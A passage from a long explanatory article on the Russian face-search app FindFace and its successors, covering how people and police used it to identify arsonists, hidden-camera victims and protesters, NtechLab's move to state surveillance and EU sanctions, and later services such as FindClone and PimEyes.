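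Gainutdinov did describe some remedies. People could ask a service how it handled their data and demand that it delete the data and stop processing it. If the service refused, they could go to court, and if it ignored the court's order, they could ask Roskomnadzor to block it. If he was right, Perlin was charging 459 rubles a month for something close to what the law entitled people to demand for free. Gainutdinov did not know whether anyone had asked the regulator to block a service this way. He called the 2006 law on personal data outdated and said it was hard to tell how cases like FindFace would end.

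Kaspersky wrote that FindFace "works absolutely legally" because it did not store data to reveal what users had hidden in their VK settings. Cuthbertson reported this in Newsweek as a finding that nothing illegal was happening. But Kaspersky, a security company, cited no law. It showed that FindFace respected VK's privacy settings, but did not address consent or the duty to notify Roskomnadzor.

Roskomnadzor does not appear to have commented publicly on FindFace in 2016. VK's only known public response was the notice on the page of the Dvach group it had banned, which concerned the attack on its users, not the search engine. Biometric Update reported that VK objected in 2019 to SearchFace, a similar service, alleging that it had collected data without consent and against VK's rules. VK could have made the same complaint about FindFace, unless it had given Perlin's team permission to collect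 the photos.

### Arsonists, cold cases and hidden cameras

Kabakov told Tech Insider that the technology did society more good than harm. The example its makers gave most often was an arson case in St. Petersburg. In April 2016 two young men set fire to a new residential building, and a camera in the elevator filmed their faces. The residents got the footage from the management company. One of them, Andrei Smirnov, uploaded stills to FindFace and found profiles that showed where the men worked, where they had studied and who their friends were. The residents gave this information to the police.

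The story changed as it spread. NtechLab's spokesperson said a resident had posted the video on Pikabu, a Russian site similar to Reddit, where commenters suggested using FindFace. McGill's *FindFace* (2016), a notice for an Economist podcast, credits the Moscow police with the search. Turovsky's version is the most reliable because he names and quotes the resident, but he doesn't say whether the police charged anyone.

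Chiel hoped that the residents had found the right men, since NtechLab had a "27 percent failure rate," a number he got by subtracting the company's contest score from 100. By Kukharenko's figures for the FindFace index, the first result was wrong 40 percent of the time, so there was more reason to worry than Chiel realized. Smirnov's neighbors also learned where the suspects worked before any investigator had confirmed who they were. Smirnov remarked that in Soviet times the suspects' employers would have heard about it immediately.

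The claim about police work has much weaker support. Kukharenko told the specialists at NIST that police in Udmurtia, a region west of the Urals, had found the suspect by photo on VK in more than half of their cold cases. NtechLab based this claim on emails it said it had received from the police. Kukharenko did not say how many cases there were, and the method works only when police already have a picture of the suspect. Finding someone's profile does not prove they committed the crime. Kabakov told the Guardian that cases were "being solved" after years without progress, but he named none in the published accounts.

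Turovsky investigated a case in which both a harasser and a man trying to help the victims used FindFace. In early June 2016 a stranger used the app to find a woman's VK profile, then wrote to her that he had a video of her using the toilet in a Moscow coffee shop. Her relative, a system administrator whom Turovsky calls Vadim Gusygin, then downloaded hundreds of similar videos from hidden-camera forums. He bought a premium account, spent about 30 hours going through screenshots, and used FindFace to identify other women so that he could warn them and find out where the cameras were.

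One of them, Polina Anisimova, did not take his message seriously until she found herself in a video on one of the forums. Gusygin put her in touch with other victims, and they planned to go to the police. The warnings were useful because the videos were already circulating and most of the women probably did not know. But they were similar to the message that had frightened his relative, since both came from a stranger who had traced a woman from a video of her in a toilet. Most of the women never answered him, and one called him a "sicko." His relative, who worked for Moscow's city government, did not sign the victims' petition because she was afraid of losing her job.

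## Protesters identified, public access closed, and what followed, 2017 to 2026

FindFace stayed open to the public after the harassment of 2016, and the following summer someone used it to identify political protesters. On 12 June 2017 thousands of people across Russia joined anti-corruption rallies organized by the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Later that month an anonymous website called Je Suis Maidan began publishing photos of people at the Moscow rally, with their names and links to their VK pages. (The Maidan is the square in Kyiv where protesters helped bring down Ukraine's president in 2014.) On 7 July the site added protesters from other regions, according to Meduza's *‘We’ll find you, too’*.

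The site's operators claimed to have identified nearly 100 people in Moscow and several hundred elsewhere. The Moscow Times' *Anonymous Website Outs Russian Anti-Corruption Demonstrators* put the Moscow figure at around 75. The operators took many of their pictures from the press, including a gigapixel photo from the pro-Kremlin tabloid Life.ru. A billion-pixel photo suits face search because one person in a crowd still looks sharp when enlarged. The operators wrote that they had used "different means to identify the faces," so some names may not have come from FindFace.

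People at unauthorized rallies risked being detained, expelled from university or fired. Those who got home without being stopped had escaped most of that risk until a website published their names. Meduza and The Moscow Times do not report that anyone lost a job or a university place because of the list. Its VK page had only four subscribers. One told Meduza she followed it to find out whether any of her friends held political views she disagreed with.

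At least one man said he was on the list by mistake. He told the website Open Russia that he had come to central Moscow for a festival on Russia Day, a public holiday that fell on the same date as the protest. FindFace had apparently recognized him correctly, but the operators had wrongly assumed that everyone in the photos was protesting.

A YouTube channel called FindFace carried a video of the app identifying police and protesters at the Moscow rally, and Meduza thought the video showed how Je Suis Maidan worked. Other videos on the channel showed the app identifying sports fans and attractive women at public events. Perlin told Open Russia that his team was not behind the channel, but would ask for the video's removal "if we really didn't like it." Protesters who wanted to hide from the search still had to pay.

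### NtechLab's other customers

NtechLab had been looking for larger customers since the app's first months. In May 2016 it advertised FindFace.Pro, an online service for businesses, in slides for NIST specialists. A customer could upload up to a billion of its own photos, and the software would search them and estimate each person's age, gender and emotion. The company launched the service that October. Biometric Update's *NtechLab launches facial recognition as a service for businesses* suggested it for shopping malls, concert halls and casinos, and described the VK search as a "proof-of-concept service." Kabakov expected governments to become the fastest-growing market, especially for border control, criminal police and city safety.

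Businesses were slow to buy NtechLab's facial recognition. PYMNTS's *NTechLab’s FindFace Facial Recognition Technology Has Applications In Retail, Public Safety* reported that the company had to approach businesses with proposals because few understood how they could use the technology and people were uneasy about privacy.

The city of Moscow was a more promising customer. NtechLab held a trial with the city's cameras in 2016, the year Biometric Update published *Facial recognition startup to cover Moscow's CCTV network*, and Moscow announced the deployment in September 2017. Biometric Update's *Another facial recognition firm sees money in biometric mining* cites a Forbes article reporting that NtechLab had received at least $3.2 million for this work by January 2020. Perlin's sales in mid-2016 were at most $700 a day, or about $255,000 a year. At that rate, the app would have taken more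 than 12 years to bring in $3.2 million, and NtechLab received only a license fee from it.

Rostec's *NtechLab Face Recognition System Prevents Sponsor’s Trophy Theft* credits FindFace Security, NtechLab's product for surveillance cameras, with helping police detain more than 180 offenders at the 2018 World Cup in Russia, including some on the federal wanted list. Rostec, a state-owned technology and arms group, ran many of the tournament's security systems, so it had an interest in making them look good. It does not report how many people the police stopped because of a false match.

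### The end of public search in September 2018

FindFace went offline in September 2018, two months after the World Cup. Bellingcat's *Using the New Russian Facial Recognition Site SearchFace* attributes this to a move to "solutions tailored for government and business," a phrase it quotes without giving a source. Meduza's *Creeped out by Facebook’s algorithms?* also says the creators decided to focus on corporate products, and AlgorithmWatch writes that NtechLab announced it would withdraw its algorithm from public access. The original announcement is hard to find today, so the company's explanation is known mainly from these short accounts.

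AlgorithmWatch's version fits how the business worked. Perlin's team depended on NtechLab's algorithm, so NtechLab could end the service by ending the license. None of the three accounts reports what Perlin thought of the decision.

They also don't connect the closure with the harassment or with pressure from VK. The harassment is unlikely to have been the direct cause, since the app stayed online for 29 months after the Dvach campaign began and for more than a year after Je Suis Maidan appeared. VK threatened later services with lawsuits, but there is no record of a similar threat against FindFace. Some time after the summer of 2018, VK began letting users lock their whole profiles, which would have made new photos harder to collect. That may have made the app less attractive to keep, but nobody involved has given it as a reason.

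Commercial motives convincingly explain why NtechLab wanted government contracts, but the company could have signed them and kept licensing the app. Perhaps it worried that an app known for exposing women would put off business customers who were already nervous about privacy. It may also have found it awkward to charge the police for something anyone could use for 149 rubles a month.

### A VK search for security customers

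NtechLab may have kept searching VK after the app closed. *Face Search* (2018), a page from NtechLab's manual for FindFace Security, describes how an operator could look for a face in two databases. One contained "events," the faces that the customer's own cameras had recorded. The other was an external database, listed as "social network vk.com."

The operator selected a recorded event or uploaded a photo, chose to search "Events" or "Social networks," and started the search. A guard could therefore take an unknown visitor's face from a camera and look for that person on VK. The default similarity threshold was 0.75, which the operator could change, and the system displayed a confidence level for every face it found. Lowering the threshold produces more candidates, including more wrong matches.

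So NtechLab had built, or at least documented, a VK search for security customers as well as for the public. The page's 2018 copyright notice does not show that this search outlived the app, because FindFace was still open to everyone for more than eight months of that year. The surviving copy is also on what looks like a test site for a Chinese translation, where an old page could easily have stayed online. The page does not show which customers had the function, whether they used it, or when NtechLab removed it.

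### SearchFace and FindClone

The public had a replacement within five months. On 11 February 2019 Russian internet users discovered SearchFace, a free website that compared an uploaded photo with half a billion pictures from VK, twice as many as FindFace had indexed in 2016. One of its creators told Meduza he wanted to test his algorithm on a very large collection, including poor photos and partly hidden faces. He said the site had become public "almost accidentally" and had no connection to FindFace. Tens of thousands of people visited it within a day.

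The Meduza journalist Sultan Suleimanov uploaded a picture of himself pulling a face. SearchFace found his VK page, several fake accounts that used his photos, and pictures he had never seen from a friend's wedding. It also recognized the journalist Oleg Kashin in a photo where a poster hid part of his face, which Facebook's automatic tagging had failed to do. Meduza tested only a few well-known people, so the results show what the search could do at its best but not how often it failed.

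Bellingcat uploaded a photo of Bato Dambaev, a Russian soldier from an earlier investigation. The first three results were him, and his matches scored between about 0.80 and 0.85. Bellingcat also tried people who were not on VK. For Alex O'Connell, an American college basketball player, the site found only strangers, with scores no higher than 0.60. The best matches for his teammate Zion Williamson were two other men, at 0.71 and 0.70, followed by the professional players Giannis Antetokounmpo and Russell Westbrook, who look little like him.

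A threshold of 0.75 would have kept Dambaev and rejected all the strangers, but three people are far too few to base a threshold on. Williamson's results are a reason not to use a single threshold for everybody. Bellingcat suspected that the algorithm was worse at distinguishing people of ethnicities uncommon in Russia, or that it had too few similar faces to learn from. If so, strangers would score higher as matches for people in some groups, who would then face more false matches.

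VK reacted much faster than it had in 2016. On 13 February, two days after the discovery, it announced that it would sue SearchFace for "gross violations" of its rules. According to Transitions Online's *Anonymous Russian Facial ID Makers Face Lawsuit* (2019), VK's complaint was that SearchFace had mined huge numbers of profiles without their owners' consent. In response, SearchFace removed the links to VK profiles from its results but kept showing the matching photos. Biometric Update's *Site using facial recognition to match photos from Russian social media network* described the site as "sued" in its headline, but its text mentions only a threat to sue.

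Without the links, a user had a picture but no name, though a reverse image search could sometimes find the page where the picture had appeared. Bellingcat published two ways of doing this and called neither foolproof.

FindClone soon replaced SearchFace and restored the direct links. AlgorithmWatch uses the later name for the whole period, including the discovery in February 2019. New users registered with a mobile phone number and got about 20 searches before they had to pay, and by 2022 a subscription cost about $5 a month. A journalist used the service to identify its developers, two young mathematicians from Dagestan named Gadzhi Saidov and Yuri Zdanovich. Saidov said he was unlikely to sell the software to the state, which he expected to use it against political opponents rather than criminals.

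Refusing the state did not prevent abuse by private users. On Dvach, subscribers repeatedly offered their unused searches to others before the searches expired, so people could look for a stranger without an account of their own. People replied with pictures of teenagers, stills from sex tapes and a photo of a woman who had "refused to hire" one of them. In December 2019 a woman on a forum for escorts warned the others that users of a new service were sending screenshots to women's friends and relatives.

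FindClone also let protesters identify police officers, as Je Suis Maidan had identified protesters. After officers beat demonstrators in Moscow on 27 July 2019, an anti-corruption project called Municipal Scanner began publishing the officers' names and VK profiles. The investigator Ruslan Leviev thought it had used FindClone and the image search of Yandex, Russia's main search engine. Several officers complained of threats, and Moscow's police chief reportedly ordered his staff to delete photos that showed their faces. Within days another website claimed to name the protesters. Police later hid their faces behind masks and tinted helmets, which protesters could not easily do.

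VK also threatened to sue FindClone. The lawyer Sarkis Darbinyan told AlgorithmWatch that, in his view, the network wanted to be the only company that could exploit its users' data, rather than to protect their privacy. Despite the threat, journalists were still using FindClone in 2022 to identify Russian soldiers in Ukraine.

### Why deleted and locked photos still turned up

In 2016, Kaspersky's editors removed their photos from VK and disappeared from FindFace's results. This defense was much weaker against SearchFace, because its developer had collected the photos in the summer of 2018, before VK allowed people to lock their profiles. Locking a profile afterward kept out new visitors but did not remove the photos already collected.

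He also told Meduza that SearchFace did not save its collection of photos. The site could search half a billion photos without storing them because a search needs only their feature vectors. At the 320 bytes per face that Kukharenko's figures imply for NtechLab, half a billion vectors would fill 160 gigabytes, a small fraction of the space the pictures would take. The site needed only a picture's address to show it to a user.

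Bellingcat found that SearchFace's results linked directly to image files on VK's servers, and that VK left the files at those addresses even after a user deleted the profile. Locking a profile hid the page on which a photo appeared, but anyone who already had the file's address could still open the photo. VK could have removed the pictures from the results by deleting the files or changing their addresses. The vectors would still have been in SearchFace's index, and if the developer had stored the owners' names or profile numbers with them, the search could still have identified people.

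People could also be found through photos on other people's pages. Dambaev had deleted his profile after a documentary about him in 2015, but SearchFace found him in group photos posted by another soldier from his unit and on what was probably a relative's page. He could not have removed those pictures himself. To stay out of such a search, a person would need everyone who had ever posted a photo of them to remove it before someone copied the collection.

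### NtechLab in 2025 and 2026

NtechLab now sells mainly to the authorities and still uses the FindFace name for its products. Its current system, FindFace Multi, recognizes silhouettes, clothing and cars as well as faces. In www1.ru's *ИИ от NtechLab умеет узнавать людей спустя десятилетия* (2025), NtechLab's chief executive, Alexey Palamarchuk, said its AI could identify people from photos taken decades earlier. Recognition across ages was FaceN's weak point in the MegaFace contest, and Palamarchuk gave no test results showing how much it has improved.

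The police in the Novosibirsk region of Siberia use FindFace Multi on city cameras. NtechLab's press office said the system had helped find 250 missing children there in under a year and a half, with an accuracy above 99.9 percent (Мулько, 2026, *Российский ИИ помог найти 250 пропавших детей в Новосибирской области*). The company did not say how many of the children the police would have found anyway, or what the percentage measures. If it meant one false alarm for every thousand passers-by, cameras that scanned a million faces a day would still produce a thousand false alarms.

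In September 2026, ComNews' *Нейросеть NtechLab сделает улицы и парки Республики Тыва безопаснее* (2026) announced a similar system for streets and parks in Tuva, a republic on the Mongolian border. CNews' *Отечественные нейросети NtechLab усилят безопасность на Кубани* (2026) reported that the Krasnodar region in the south had begun using NtechLab's software to find criminals. ComNews calls NtechLab a technology partner of Rostec, but AlgorithmWatch wrote in 2022 that state companies appeared to control it completely after a co-founder left.

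Moscow remains the most controversial customer. Its police used the city's face recognition system to monitor and detain journalists, opposition activists and peaceful protesters, and to find men evading the draft, according to the European Union's *Council Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/1495* (2023). The regulation describes no individual cases, but the political scientist Anatoly Reshetnikov told AlgorithmWatch that officers could identify people from the cameras and detain them at home a few hours later, instead of beating them in public squares. Lawyers and shelter workers said police also used the cameras to find women who had fled violent husbands, after the husbands reported them missing. The activist Alyona Popova sued the city over the system, but a court quickly threw out her case, according to Machine Learning Times.

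The EU put NtechLab on its human rights sanctions list in July 2023 for providing technical or material support for these abuses. It also listed Tevian, another supplier of the Moscow system. On 15 June 2026 the EU added IPJSC NTK, a Kaliningrad holding company that had taken over NtechLab's operations. The Council of the European Union's *Council Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1362* (2026) groups it with security officers, judges and doctors listed over the persecution, poisoning and death of Navalny. The charge against the company concerns surveillance of his supporters and anti-war protesters, not the poisoning. The Moscow Times (2026) reported the listing as part of a wider round of sanctions that also covered Russia's "shadow fleet" of tankers.

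The sanctions have not closed NtechLab's home market, as the new regional systems of 2026 show. Its software may also have gone to Iran. UNN's *Russia handed over NtechLab facial recognition software to Iran* summarizes a Le Monde report that the buyers included Iran's Ministry of Intelligence and organizations linked to the Revolutionary Guards. If the report is right, NtechLab's technology reached security services known for pursuing dissidents, despite the company's earlier promise to ban customers who misused it.

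### Where the public can still search by face

It is unclear whether FindClone is still running in 2026. Operating similar services in Russia has become legally riskier. According to The New Times, a criminal provision from late 2024 carries up to five years in prison for creating services that look up leaked personal data. Police searched the team behind one such service, Eye of God, in February 2025. But FindClone collected photos that people had posted themselves, and it is not clear that a court would treat those as leaked data.

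Search4faces offers much the same thing for free. According to Habr, its databases include more than 1.1 billion VK profile pictures, over four times the number of photos in FindFace's 2016 index, and 125 million images from TikTok. There are many other services. Silverman (2025) sent questions to nine of them for *How 9 facial recognition services handle images, disclose ownership, and more*. Some would not reveal who owned them, and one was based in Iran.

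The best known is PimEyes, which searches billions of images from ordinary websites but not from social networks. Users upload a photo of a face and get links to other pictures of the same person. PimEyes does not supply names, but the linked pages often do. In March 2022 the Dutch journalist Henk van Ess used PimEyes to try to identify a woman in a Russian embassy propaganda video about the siege of Mariupol, and posted a match with a woman in Magadan, on Russia's Pacific coast. The woman in Magadan had no connection to the video. Van Ess soon announced that the match was wrong, but her picture stayed in his thread.

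PimEyes defends itself much as Kukharenko defended FindFace. Biometric Update's *US senator escalates fight with PimEyes over ICE doxing* reports that the company's representative, Gobronidze, said PimEyes only returned links that were already public and kept no database of identities. Senator Blackburn replied that it "discovers, recovers, concentrates, and links information once scattered." Her argument is stronger, because people pay PimEyes to find pictures they could not have found themselves.

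European regulators have had little success in stopping PimEyes. Someone complained to the Hamburg data protection authority in July 2020, and the authority took more than five years to decide. According to *No action taken against PimEyes*, by the Austrian privacy group noyb, the authority considered the service illegal but only sent a letter, because PimEyes appeared to be based in Dubai and did not answer inquiries. During the proceedings, the company also gave addresses in Poland, the Seychelles and Belize. noyb announced a lawsuit against the authority on 30 April 2026, according to MLex's *Noyb sues Hamburg data watchdog over lack of action against PimEyes* (2026). The group argues that the authority could freeze the company's money in Europe, order its service providers to delete the data, or act against its managing director in Georgia.
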